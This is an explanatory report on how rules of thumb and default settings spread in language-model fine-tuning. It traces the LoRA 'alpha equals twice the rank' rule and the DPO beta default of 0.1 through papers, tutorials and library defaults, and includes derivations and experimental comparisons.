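# How rules of thumb and unsourced numbers spread in the fine-tuning of language models

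## What is being tuned, and what counts as folklore

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or feedback. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, write in a certain style, handle a specialised subject or refuse dangerous requests. Pre-training, the stage before it, takes trillions of words of text and millions of dollars, but a university group or a hobbyist can fine-tune a small model with one rented graphics processor.

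Every fine-tuning run has settings that someone must choose before training starts. Practitioners call them hyperparameters to distinguish them from the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. People take hyperparameter values from tutorials, documentation, videos, colleagues and, increasingly, the answers of other language models. Some of these values come with a supporting experiment, while others never had one, or had one that people stopped mentioning as they passed the value on.

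### One run from start to finish

A developer who wants a language model to answer customers' questions about a product first picks a model. Stephen Diehl's undated blog tutorial, *Introduction to Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, uses a three-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that has already had some training in following instructions. Such a model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

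Each example pairs a question with the answer the developer wants. Most go into a training set. The developer holds back the rest as a validation set for checks during the run and a test set for a check at the end.

Training compares the model's predictions with the desired answers, and the loss measures the gap. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The software calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the average loss, then moves it a little in that direction. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. The model can lose abilities it already had if the rate is too high, and it hardly changes if the rate is too low.

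The software updates the weights once per batch of examples, averaging over the batch. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 20, one pass through the data (an epoch) makes 50 updates, and three epochs make 150. Doubling the batch size halves the number of updates, so a learning rate that worked with batches of 20 may be too low with batches of 40. Settings often interact in this way, which is one reason a single number copied from someone else's run can work poorly.

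Evaluation comes last and is easy to do badly. If the loss keeps falling on the training set while it rises on the validation set, the model is overfitting, which means it has begun to memorise its examples. A low validation loss shows only that the model assigns high probability to one particular wording of each answer. To find out whether the model's own answers are correct, or whether it still refuses what it should refuse, the developer has to generate some answers and have a person or a program grade them.

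Updating every weight takes a lot of memory; Diehl gives 160 to 192 gigabytes for a model with seven billion of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that. It freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. The rank is the inner size of those small matrices and limits how complicated a change they can make, while another setting, alpha, scales their effect. (Diehl describes the rank as the number of matrices, which is a mistake: there are two at any rank.)

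In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example is instead a prompt with two answers, labeled to show which is better. Training widens the gap in probability between the better answer and the worse one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. DPO doesn't need the separate reward model that an older approach first trained to predict people's preferences.

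In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the language model writes several answers to one prompt, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. GRPO needs no human-written example answers, and it suits tasks with a checkable result, such as arithmetic or code. Both DPO and GRPO have a setting called beta, which controls how strongly training ties the model to the reference model. Developers can run either method with LoRA, and many do so through TRL, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face.

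### Why people borrow settings

Suppose the developer considers four values for each of just five settings, say the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs, the rank and alpha. That makes 1,024 combinations. Training repeatedly to compare values is called a sweep, and a sweep of every combination would cost about $44,000 if each run took a day on the A100 processor that Diehl prices at about $43 a day. There are cheaper ways to search, but they also need sensible starting values.

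The companies with the strongest models could publish full fine-tuning recipes, including the data, the settings and the attempts that failed, but they rarely do. Their system cards, the reports that accompany a new model, describe abilities and safety tests at length. A recipe for a very large model also might not suit one with three billion weights. Diehl calls fine-tuning "under-documented", especially its libraries and hyperparameters, and wrote the tutorial for that reason.

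In the tutorial, Diehl advises a starting LoRA rank of 8, an alpha of twice the rank, and a dropout of 0.05 (dropout sets a random share of values to zero during training, to discourage memorising). Diehl credits the original LoRA paper for the rank but gives no source for the alpha rule or the dropout. Both may still be good advice, but a reader cannot recover their provenance, meaning the model, data and test behind them. Without it, the reader cannot tell whether the numbers came from a training run at all or, if they did, how closely that run resembles the planned one.

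### What folklore means

*Folklore in Software Engineering* (Enoiu, Malm and Gay, 2026) defines folklore as "informally transmitted, traditional, and emergent narratives, heuristics, and artifacts" that circulate within occupational groups and shape their identity, values and shared knowledge. This definition includes jokes and office memes as well as rules of thumb. This report uses the word more narrowly, to mean knowledge that fine-tuning practitioners pass on informally, which may be true, false, or true only under some conditions.

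The three researchers started from academic folklore studies. One of them then searched Google and Google Scholar for "software engineering folklore" and screened the results by title. From the 13 publications they ended up with, they drew 15 items of folklore, including the "10x developer" and the belief that removing dead code improves performance and makes software easier to maintain. They also interviewed 12 practitioners in Sweden. One had watched project managers multiply developers' time estimates by pi. Another described colleagues who wanted a technology because a big tech company used it, whether or not they had that company's problems of scale. Copying a large laboratory's settings for a small model can rest on the same reasoning.

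The study is small, and the researchers describe their literature search as informal. They recruited interviewees through their own networks and got mostly people with long careers, so the interviews cannot show how common any belief is. The interviews do give the definition some basis in people's experience at work.

Enoiu and colleagues want teams to ask where a belief came from and what it is good for, challenge the unhelpful ones, and keep what works in their own context. The belief about dead code may be worth keeping, since one of the 13 publications is an experiment that confirmed its benefits for code structure and resource use in one specific setting. Enoiu and colleagues also note that researchers have collected beliefs but have hardly studied how they pass from one practitioner to the next.

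### Beliefs and data in software engineering

Software researchers have tried several times to find out whether practitioners' beliefs match the evidence, and it matters a good deal what each of them measured.

For *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (2016), Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird sent a survey to about 2,500 people at Microsoft and received 564 responses. Respondents rated 16 claims about what makes code better or worse and ranked the influences behind their strongest opinions. Personal experience came first by a wide margin, ahead of peers and managers. Research papers came fifth of six, above only "other".

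The researchers then checked one disputed claim, that geographically scattered teams write code as good as that of teams in one place, against the records of two projects with roughly 400,000 files each. Members of both projects had plenty of experience, but those in one tended to reject the claim and those in the other tended to accept it. In both projects, location made almost no difference to the number of bug fixes once the researchers had allowed for file size, number of changes, number of developers and ownership, so the group that tended to reject the claim was wrong.

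Devanbu and colleagues suggest how that can happen. An earlier study at Microsoft had found 15% more defects in components built across several buildings, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for how many developers had worked on each component. Someone who sees only the raw pattern will blame distance. Someone fine-tuning a model can make the same mistake by raising the rank and the learning rate together and crediting the improvement to the rank. The survey does not discredit practitioners in general, though, because the claim they agreed with most, that code reviews improve quality, is supported by strong evidence.

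Shrikanth and Menzies (2019), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, tested ten beliefs about where bugs occur on 37 open-source projects. The beliefs came from a survey of 395 practitioners. For each release, they correlated a property of every file with the number of bugs developers fixed in it over the next six months. The most popular belief, that files with a complex history of changes tend to be buggy, had 76% agreement but relatively weak support in the data. Only 30% agreed with one of the two best-supported beliefs, which concerned files whose main owners had written few of the lines.

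The rest were unstable, which is the more useful result for anyone who borrows numbers. Large effects in one release of a project had disappeared by a later one. A developer could learn such a rule from real data and be wrong about it within a year or two.

In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2021) tested five older beliefs against records from 1,356 developers, who had all done the same ten exercises on training courses between 1995 and 2006. They found support for only one, that attention to quality early on saves work later. They found none for the rule that it takes 5,000 hours to turn a novice into an expert. The researchers set that threshold at three years of experience, and developers above and below it produced code at about the same rate and with about as many defects. However, the exercises were 100 to 200 lines long,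 and experience may help more in larger systems.

Shrikanth and colleagues also found no support for the belief that individual developers differ considerably in performance, the academic form of the "10x developer". But the correlation they computed, between developers' speed and their defects, was about zero, and it doesn't measure how much faster the fastest developer is than the slowest.

In *Fact and folklore in software engineering*, Bossavit (2010) traced the 10x claim through its citations to an experiment that Sackman, Erikson and Grant published in 1968. They tested whether 12 programmers did better online or offline, and were surprised by how much individuals differed. According to the blogger Derek Jones, a first paper on this work had appeared in 1967, and a critique in the same issue pointed out the wide margin of uncertainty in the measurements. Later writers left out the uncertainty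 and wrote that "numerous studies" had shown the difference.

Bossavit, in *The Making of Myths*, borrows the word "citogenesis" for what happens when an authority makes an informal claim, later authors cite it as research, and still later authors count each of those citations as an independent replication.

Steve McConnell, whose list of references was Bossavit's main target, replied source by source in *Origins of 10X*. His reply has some force. Several of the cited works do contain measured differences, mostly between about 5 to 1 and 25 to 1, and one of them covers 166 working professionals. But by McConnell's own account, two items on the list draw on the same data and two others concern teams rather than individuals, so the list contains fewer independent studies of individuals than it appears to. Bossavit has since disowned the 2010 article in favour of a fuller critique in his book,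 *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*. His main objection is that the claim is too vague to test, because its supporters disagree about whether the best programmer is ten times better than the average one or than the worst. The claim is disputed, but "debunked" would be too strong.

The book's sample chapters on Leanpub, its publisher's site, include a cleaner case. The "cone of uncertainty" is a chart on which early estimates for a software project may be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. Barry Boehm printed it in 1981, with a footnote describing the ranges as "determined subjectively". In 1990 Luiz Laranjeira cited that section of Boehm's book and called the result "empirically validated". McConnell cited Laranjeira's paper as research in 1996. No one had lied or added any data. Bossavit had also taught the chart to engineers before he read the footnote.

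### Defaults, thresholds and claimed gains

The numbers that circulate about fine-tuning do different jobs, and they lose their conditions in different ways.

A default is the value a software library uses when the user specifies none. Diehl's tutorial installs version 4.44.2 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which has a default learning rate of 0.00005. A developer who does not set a learning rate will use this one, perhaps without knowing it.

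A threshold is a number people use to decide that something is wrong, or that they have enough of something. Diehl reports that the LIMA project fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 high-quality pairs of instructions and responses, and that the result was comparable to GPT-3. If someone shortens this to "a thousand examples are enough", it becomes a threshold that leaves out the model's size and how carefully the examples were chosen.

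A claimed gain depends as much on the baseline, the method used for comparison, as on the new method. Diehl writes that LoRA can reduce the number of trainable weights by up to 10,000 times. The 2021 LoRA paper reports that figure for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. In a common design with seven billion weights and 32 layers, putting rank-8 matrices beside two of the weight matrices in each layer leaves about 4.2 million weights to train, a reduction of roughly 1,700 times. That is still a very large reduction, but a developer who planned for 10,000 times would be off by a factor of about six.

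A reader can ask of any such number whether it has a source, whether anyone has tested it, and whether it holds for the model, data and purpose at hand. People often treat an answer to one question as an answer to all three. The cone of uncertainty had a good source, but no one had tested it. Most of the beliefs that Shrikanth and Menzies examined held in some releases and not in others, so a successful test in one release was a poor guide to the next. The tutorial gives no source for its dropout of 0.05, but a developer could try that value and find that it works well.

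The hardest thing to establish without a test run is whether a borrowed number holds for a new setup, and asking other practitioners helps only a little. *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (Vogelsang, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 109 practitioners about 21 published statements on requirements such as speed and reliability. Agreement depended strongly on working context for some statements and was much the same across contexts for others. Because the survey measured opinion, a split by context is only a hint that a general statement has hidden conditions. In fine-tuning, people can at least write most of the conditions down: the model, the data, the method, the other settings and the test. A developer who has these for a borrowed learning rate can see what differs from the planned run and check that difference first.

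## How a setting loses its conditions: the LoRA alpha rule

Readers can trace the history of Diehl's advice to set alpha to twice the rank, because LoRA's inventors wrote down how they chose alpha and other researchers have since tried different values. The inventors kept alpha constant when the rank changed, whereas today's rule scales alpha with the rank.

### What alpha multiplies

LoRA adds a correction, (α/r)BA, to a layer's frozen weight matrix W, where B and A are two small trainable matrices. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, so their product has the same shape as W. When W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank r is 16, B and A together hold only about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

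A starts with small random values and B starts at zero, so the correction is zero at first and the model's behavior is unchanged. After training, a developer can add (α/r)BA to W and store the sum as a single matrix.

The fraction α/r multiplies the update that the two small matrices learn. The last row of this table uses rank-stabilized LoRA, a 2023 variant that divides alpha by the square root of the rank.

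| How the multiplier is set | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2r, divided by r | 2 | 2 |
| α = 16, divided by r | 1 | 0.25 |
| α = 16, divided by √r | 4 | 2 |

When the rank increases from 16 to 64, alpha rises from 32 to 128 under the popular rule, but the multiplier stays at 2 because the rank cancels out. Following the rule therefore means using the formula W + 2BA at every rank. With a fixed alpha, the same increase in rank would reduce the multiplier to a quarter of its original value.

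### How alpha relates to the learning rate

A larger multiplier makes each training step change the layer more, much as a larger learning rate does. A short derivation gives the exact relationship.

If s is the multiplier, then s·BA = (√s·B)(√s·A), so we can fold s into the matrices by defining B′ = √s·B and A′ = √s·A. The layer then computes W + B′A′ with no multiplier. We still need to work out the initial values of B′ and A′ and how fast they change during training.

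The matrices B′ = √s·B and A′ = √s·A start √s times as large as B and A. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's full weight matrix, and η the learning rate. Plain gradient descent subtracts η·s·G·Aᵀ from B at each step, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns swapped. Because B′ is √s times B, the same step subtracts η·s·G·A′ᵀ from B′. Without the multiplier s, the step would subtract η·G·A′ᵀ, so B′ moves as if the learning rate were s times as large. The same holds for A′. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying alpha by k is therefore equivalent to multiplying the initial matrices by √k and the learning rate by k.

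Most people fine-tune with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If every gradient doubles, Adam's step stays the same, apart from the effect of epsilon, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. B then moves equally far whatever the multiplier is, and B′ moves √s times as far. Under Adam, multiplying alpha by k is equivalent to multiplying both the initial matrices and the learning rate by √k. (Weight decay and gradient clipping, which many recipes add, need their own adjustments before the match is exact.)

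Under Adam, going from α = r to α = 2r has the same effect as raising the learning rate by 41% and making the initial A 41% larger. The initial B stays the same because it is zero.

Alpha and the learning rate are not interchangeable because of the larger initial A. In the first few steps their effects look the same, since doubling either one doubles the change to the layer. Later their effects differ, because a higher learning rate moves A away from its starting values faster, while a higher alpha under Adam does not.

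### An untuned constant

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method and the formula in *LoRA*. They set alpha to "the first r we try" and did not tune it, because under Adam changing alpha has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, provided the developer also rescales the initial matrices. This agrees with the derivation above. They also kept alpha constant so that they could change the rank without searching for new settings. If the first rank was 8, alpha would still be 8 at rank 64, where today's rule gives 128.

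The ratio of alpha to rank varies across the settings Hu and colleagues published. For RoBERTa base and DeBERTa XXL, two models for classifying and comparing text, they used an alpha of 8 at rank 8, a ratio of 1. For RoBERTa large, which has 355 million weights, they used 16 at rank 8, a ratio of 2. For GPT-2 they used 32 at rank 4, a ratio of 8. They neither recommended the ratio of 2 nor compared it with anything.

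"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" didn't tune alpha, but it swept the learning rate, the number of epochs and the batch size for RoBERTa, and it tuned the learning rate for every combination of method and dataset for GPT-3. Leaving alpha untuned did little harm because the learning rate was tuned. Someone who copies both alpha and the learning rate to a new model is using a learning rate that wasn't tuned for it, so the untuned alpha can do more harm.

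### How the ratio became advice

By October 2023 the ratio was built into at least one popular training script. In Lightning AI's *Finetuning LLMs with LoRA and QLoRA* (2023), Sebastian Raschka, a co-maintainer of the Lit-GPT fine-tuning code, listed its defaults as rank 8, alpha 16, a dropout of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.0003, with LoRA on only two of the weight matrices in each layer. Raschka trained Llama 2 with seven billion weights on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions and responses, and tested it on truthfulness, grammar, general facts and arithmetic. Three runs with the default settings gave very similar scores. That consistency helps when comparing settings, but it doesn't show whether the defaults were good.

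A month later, a follow-up article, *Practical Tips for Finetuning LLMs Using LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation)*, carried the rule to a wider audience. In it, Raschka already called alpha at twice the rank "a common rule of thumb" and tested whether it held at larger ranks. Raschka tried ranks of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, and 256 did best. Raschka described twice the rank as a sweet spot, which at rank 256 means an alpha of 512. But an alpha of 128 did even better at that rank, with a multiplier of 0.5 instead of 2.

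The article is inconsistent about this. Two later passages describe rank 256 with alpha 512 as the best configuration, and the list of takeaways near the top recommends setting alpha to twice the rank without mentioning the exception. Raschka says that the result was for one combination of model and dataset and that trying other ratios would not hurt, but the takeaways leave out both points.

Readers asked why the run with alpha 128 had won. Raschka answered that they could only speculate, perhaps about a balance between overfitting and underfitting. In the same reply, Raschka gave the best "r-to-alpha" ratio as 2. Taken literally, this means a rank twice as large as alpha, which matches the winning run but is the reverse of the rule α = 2r. When another reader reported overfitting at rank 256 with a different model, Raschka suggested reconsidering the rank for each new project but still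 called α = 2r a good rule of thumb.

The derivation suggests a simpler explanation, that the learning rate may have been a little high for rank 256. Under Adam, cutting alpha from 512 to 128 is equivalent to halving both the learning rate and the initial A. Raschka's article reports no separate learning-rate search for each alpha, so its results cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

The next copy, in LamaLab's *Finetuning LLMs*, part of a research group's handbook, repeats Raschka's takeaway word for word, including the formula, but leaves out the run that broke the rule. It also quotes a recommendation with better support, from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman and colleagues (2024). They advised α = 2r for instruction fine-tuning together with a rank of 256, LoRA on all the model's modules, and a sweep of learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0005, from which the developer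 picks the highest stable value. The highest rate in the sweep is 50 times the lowest, so the sweep can easily make up for a modest error in alpha.

According to *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026), Biderman and colleagues found that a higher alpha improved performance but tried nothing above 2r. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether an alpha above 2r would work better still.

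Product documentation tends to give the ratio without the sweep. The list of fine-tuning parameters from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes alpha as "Typically set to 2x the rank", with no source. It also says that the effective learning rate scales as alpha over rank. This is right for plain gradient descent and for the first steps under Adam, but over a whole Adam run the equivalent learning rate grows only with the square root of that ratio. Anyscale's *Modifying hyperparameters* has an example with rank 8, alpha 16 and dropout 0.05, the same three values as Lit-GPT in 2023. The sample code in Red Hat's *Unsloth and Training Hub* (2026) uses rank 16 and alpha 32, with a learning rate of 0.0002.

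In a Hugging Face forum thread titled *Which parameters to use for fine-tuning Llama-2-7b?*, a user with about 4,000 examples for summarising dialogue said they had read that doubling the rank was common practice. They asked for sources, having found that the advice in the official documentation was mostly to adjust the settings yourself.

Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, currently gives less definite advice. Its *LoRA fine-tuning Hyperparameters Guide* lists an alpha equal to the rank as standard and twice the rank as a "common heuristic", and its sample code sets both alpha and rank to 16. Elsewhere the guide recommends an alpha "equal to the rank, or at least 2 times the rank", which it explains as a multiplier of 1 or 2. It also argues from the formula that the multiplier should be at least 1, but the formula works with any positive multiplier, and Raschka's best run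 used 0.5.

Unsloth also suggests using alpha to reduce overfitting in a finished model, which the learning rate can no longer change. Halving alpha halves LoRA's correction, leaving the model's weights midway between the original and fine-tuned ones. This works because alpha rescales LoRA's contribution whenever the layer runs, as Raschka explains in a later FAQ.

### Dividing by the square root of the rank

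The first serious challenge to the formula itself came in December 2023, when Kalajdzievski argued in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* that dividing by r slows learning at high ranks and that the divisor should be √r.

In the first few updates, the multiplier affects the layer's output twice. B starts at zero, and its first gradient contains the multiplier once. The layer then applies the multiplier again when it uses BA. Summing over the r rows of A contributes a factor of r, so the change in the layer's output is proportional to the multiplier squared times r. With a multiplier of α/r, this is α²/r, which shrinks as the rank grows, while with α/√r the rank cancels. Kalajdzievski proved that, as the rank goes to infinity, no power of r other than 1/√r keeps learning from exploding or vanishing.

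The proof assumes plain gradient descent, and a rough version of the same calculation for Adam gives a different result. Adam's step in B doesn't depend on the multiplier, so the multiplier scales the change in output once rather than twice, and that change grows roughly with the multiplier times r. Dividing by r then keeps the change about the same size at every rank, as Hu and colleagues intended. This table gives the size of the first updates at rank 64 relative to rank 16, with the learning rate unchanged.

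| How the multiplier is set | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2r, divided by r | 4 times as large | 4 times as large |
| α = 16, divided by r | a quarter as large | the same |
| α = 16, divided by √r | the same | twice as large |

The popular rule is the least steady of the three under Adam. Under plain gradient descent, it is off by as much as a fixed alpha, but in the opposite direction. A developer who follows the rule and raises the rank also takes larger steps, even at the same learning rate. If the results improve, the developer may credit the higher rank when the larger steps were the cause.

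Kalajdzievski tested the square root by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples at ranks from 4 to 2,048, using AdamW and the Hugging Face default learning rate of 0.00005. With the ordinary divisor, all the ranks ended at about the same loss, though some of the larger ones did slightly worse. With the square root, higher ranks did better. GPT-J showed the same pattern when trained on school maths problems with a different optimizer.

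The square root may have improved results only by raising the effective learning rate. At rank 2,048 it makes the multiplier 45 times as large, which under Adam is equivalent to making the learning rate and the initial A each almost seven times as large. Kalajdzievski anticipated this objection and tried a range of learning rates for ordinary LoRA at rank 4. The best perplexity (a measure based on the loss, where lower is better) was 1.863, while rank-stabilized LoRA at rank 2,048 reached 1.836 with the default learning rate.

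This small difference answers only part of the objection. It is evidence that a very high rank can do better than a very low one. To show that the square root was responsible, Kalajdzievski would also have needed to test ordinary LoRA at rank 2,048 with a tuned learning rate. In the sweep, rank 4 did best at a learning rate of 0.0005, ten times the rate used for the main comparison, so ordinary LoRA was probably training too slowly in that comparison.

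In the original paper, Hu and colleagues found that very low ranks were enough for GPT-3. On a task of turning questions into database queries, with LoRA on two types of attention matrix, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Kalajdzievski fairly points out that the constant alpha gave higher ranks much smaller multipliers, which may have hidden some of their benefit. Hu and colleagues also cautioned that they had tuned some of their GPT-2 settings at rank 4 and that these might not suit other ranks.

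Unsloth's software has an option to divide alpha by the square root of the rank, which is off by default. The company's older *LoRA Parameters Encyclopedia* described it as "proven to work better", while Unsloth now writes that it "can sometimes improve stability". Anyone who turns it on should also reconsider alpha, because keeping alpha at twice the rank raises the multiplier from 2 to 2√r, which is 8 at rank 16 and 16 at rank 64.

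### Much larger alphas

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization*, a June 2026 paper by a team from the Chinese company JD and two universities, argued that nearly everyone's alpha is far too small. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 models with one billion and eight billion weights, varying alpha, the rank and the learning rate. The two datasets were 100,000 general instruction examples from Tulu 3 and 10,000 long reasoning examples from OpenThoughts. Each run made one pass through the data with AdamW and a batch size of 32, and the team compared losses on held-out examples.

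With alpha at 16, LoRA needed about ten times the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab had seen the same in 2025, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* turns their work into instructions for TRL. As the JD team raised alpha, the best learning rate fell and the lowest achievable loss improved, especially at high ranks. When the team raised either alpha or the learning rate alone from the same baseline, raising alpha reached a lower loss.

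They then held the learning rate at the value that suits full fine-tuning and looked for the best alpha at each rank r. The best alpha was roughly C√r, where C was 256 for the smaller model on Tulu 3, 512 for the larger one, and 1,024 for both models on OpenThoughts. With C at 256, alpha should be about 1,024 at rank 16, where the popular rule gives 32.

The team explains the advantage of alpha by looking at a single training step. If a step changes B by ΔB and A by ΔA, their product changes by BΔA + ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA. The gradient accounts for the first two terms. The third comes from changing both matrices at once and is not guaranteed to lower the loss. Under Adam, doubling alpha doubles all three terms, while doubling the learning rate doubles the first two and quadruples the third. In a small test network, training diverged when the team multiplied the learning rate by 128 but stayed stable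 when they multiplied alpha by 256.

An alpha of 1,024 is less radical than it sounds, because it is paired with a learning rate of only 0.00002. Under Adam at rank 16, that combination is equivalent to an alpha of 32 with a learning rate of about 0.00011 and an initial A about 5.7 times as large. Red Hat's sample code uses the same rank and an alpha of 32, with a learning rate of 0.0002. The two recipes' equivalent learning rates therefore differ by less than a factor of two, and the larger difference is in the starting size of A. Hu and colleagues covered that difference with a condition in 2021, when they wrote that the initialization had to scale too.

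The values of C are only weak evidence that bigger models need a bigger alpha. On Tulu 3, the larger model's C was twice the smaller model's, but its learning rate was half as high, so alpha times the learning rate was the same for both models at each rank. The team also assumed the square root, fixing the exponent at one half and fitting only C. Their data do show that the best alpha grows more slowly than the rank, which counts against any rule that sets alpha to a fixed multiple of the rank.

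The team also trained the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on maths, code and commonsense data and averaged the scores on five benchmarks. The base learning rate was 0.00002.

| Setting | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, α = r | 29.4 | 33.5 |
| Rank-stabilized LoRA | 32.8 | 37.4 |
| Large alpha from the team's formula | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Tuned learning rate | 40.2 | 42.7 |
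| Tuned alpha | 41.5 | 44.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.6 | 44.6 |

Tuning alpha did best among the LoRA settings, as the team emphasises, but tuning the learning rate alone achieved about nine-tenths of that improvement at rank 16 and four-fifths at rank 128. These shares are approximate because the team took the scores for ordinary LoRA from an earlier paper with the same settings. Tuning the learning rate also beat the team's own formula when it was used untuned. For someone who can run only one sweep, these results make alpha a slightly better choice than the learning rate, and either one much better than relying on a formula.

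A large alpha did not always do better. When the team trained a maths model on 350,000 reasoning examples at rank 64, ordinary LoRA with ten times the learning rate averaged 39.6 and the large alpha averaged 39.4. At rank 256, the large alpha scored higher, 42.8 to 40.9. The team also limits its explanation to Adam and similar optimizers.

*Sparse Spectral LoRA*, another 2026 paper, found a different best range for the multiplier. Values from 4 to 16 gave the best balance of speed and stability, while a multiplier of 2 made training slow. The paper introduces a design for medical models that handle images as well as text, and it starts the small matrices from a decomposition of the original weights instead of from random values and zeros.

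### When twice the rank is good enough

The rule is wrong as a claim about the best value. Raschka's best run used a multiplier of 0.5, while the JD team's fitted values give multipliers between 64 and 256 at rank 16, depending on the model and dataset. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in learning rates and starting matrices, so replacing 2 with another universal number would be a mistake. If a developer set alpha to 1,024 at rank 16 based on the JD team's results but kept Red Hat's learning rate of 0.0002, the first updates would be 32 times as large as with Red Hat's settings.

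The rule is mostly harmless as a starting point, provided the developer then tunes the learning rate at the rank they intend to use. Biderman and colleagues included this condition in their recommendation. The Llama 2 scores suggest that this approach loses a point or two compared with tuning alpha, and whether that matters depends on the task.

The rule causes more trouble when the learning rate was chosen for a different setup. A rate meant for full fine-tuning is likely to be much too low, and doubling alpha from r to 2r won't correct that. In the Llama 2 experiment, tuning the rate added almost 11 points at rank 16. A rate tuned at rank 8 may be too high at rank 128, because under this rule the first updates grow in proportion to the rank. Keeping alpha fixed, as LoRA's inventors did, is safer for a developer who uses Adam and wants to try several ranks with a single learning rate.

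## How software defaults turn one choice into common practice

The alpha rule spread as advice, so each developer who followed it had to read it somewhere and type it in. A default applies to every run unless the developer overrides it. People then copy the working script into notebooks and tutorials, often with the default written out, which makes it look like a deliberate choice. By the time researchers describe the value as standard, most people are using it.

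The beta of 0.1 in direct preference optimization (DPO) has travelled this whole route, and most of the steps are still on record.

### What beta controls in DPO

Before DPO, developers usually trained the language model to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty was beta times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A larger beta penalizes the same drift more heavily.

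Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution to this problem, a model that gives each answer a probability π proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), where π_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model and r is its reward. Solving for the reward gives r = β·log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when we compare their rewards.

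The last step is an assumption about people. In the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, people prefer one answer to another with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in reward and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The loss for one training pair is then

loss = −log σ(β·Δ), with Δ = log(π/π_ref) for the better answer − log(π/π_ref) for the worse one.

Δ is the log-ratio gap. It starts at zero because the model starts as a copy of the reference model. The loss therefore starts at log 2, about 0.693, for any beta. A gap of 2 means training has multiplied the odds of the better answer against the worse one by e², about 7.4. This table compares two betas at that gap.

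| At a gap of 2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| β·Δ | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Loss | 0.598 | 0.683 |
| Weight of the pair, σ(−β·Δ) | 0.450 | 0.495 |
| Weight times β | 0.0450 | 0.00495 |

Both columns describe the same model, so the lower loss at 0.1 doesn't mean the model is better. A developer who tries several betas has to compare the models' answers, or at least a measure that doesn't contain beta.

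The last row gives the size of the gradient, the push that widens the gap. Most of its apparent ninefold increase at a beta of 0.1 disappears in practice, because RMSprop, the optimizer that Rafailov and colleagues used, divides out any constant factor in the gradient, as Adam does. The remaining difference comes from the weight in the third row, which falls as the gap grows. At a gap of 20, the weight is 0.12 with a beta of 0.1 and 0.45 with a beta of 0.01. Training with the smaller beta therefore keeps widening gaps that training with the larger beta would have nearly stopped widening.

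Beta also sets the ideal size of the gap. If people prefer the better answer 73% of the time, the difference in reward is 1 and the ideal gap is 1/β, which is 10 at a beta of 0.1 and 100 at 0.01. But most datasets label each pair only once, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. The gap at the end of a run therefore also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

Answer length matters too, because the gap adds up changes in log-probability over all the tokens. For two 500-token answers, a gap of 10 takes an average shift of only 0.01 per token, while for two 50-token answers it takes 0.1. There is no obvious reason one beta should suit both lengths.

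### From an appendix to a default

The beta of 0.1 comes from an appendix, where Rafailov and colleagues said they used it with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 1e-6 (0.000001) "unless noted otherwise". Two sentences later, they noted that they used a beta of 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

In one experiment, a test on film reviews with a version of GPT-2, *Direct Preference Optimization* reports runs with betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The researchers varied beta to plot how much reward each method could achieve for a given amount of drift, not to find the best value. For the summarization test, they wrote that they "did not meaningfully tune" beta and that their results might therefore underestimate DPO.

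Leaving beta untuned was a sensible way to show that DPO needed little tuning. The results show that a beta of 0.1 worked on models of up to six billion weights, but they give no evidence that it was the best value even for those models.

TRL, the Hugging Face library, adopted 0.1 as its default for beta. The *DPO Trainer* page for version 0.9.4 lists that default, uses it in the sample code, and describes beta as "typically something in the range of 0.1 to 0.5". The page gives no source for the range, but 0.1 and 0.5 are the two values in the appendix. A developer who took this as the sensible range to search would not have tried lower values such as 0.05.

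TRL's defaults did not include the rest of the paper's recipe. In the same version, the default learning rate for DPO was 0.00005, fifty times the rate in the paper, because TRL's trainer inherited the general default of the Transformers library. One of the sample scripts on the page combines DPO with LoRA. It sets beta to 0.1, which was already the default, and does not set the learning rate. Anyone who ran it used the paper's beta with a learning rate that nobody had chosen for DPO.

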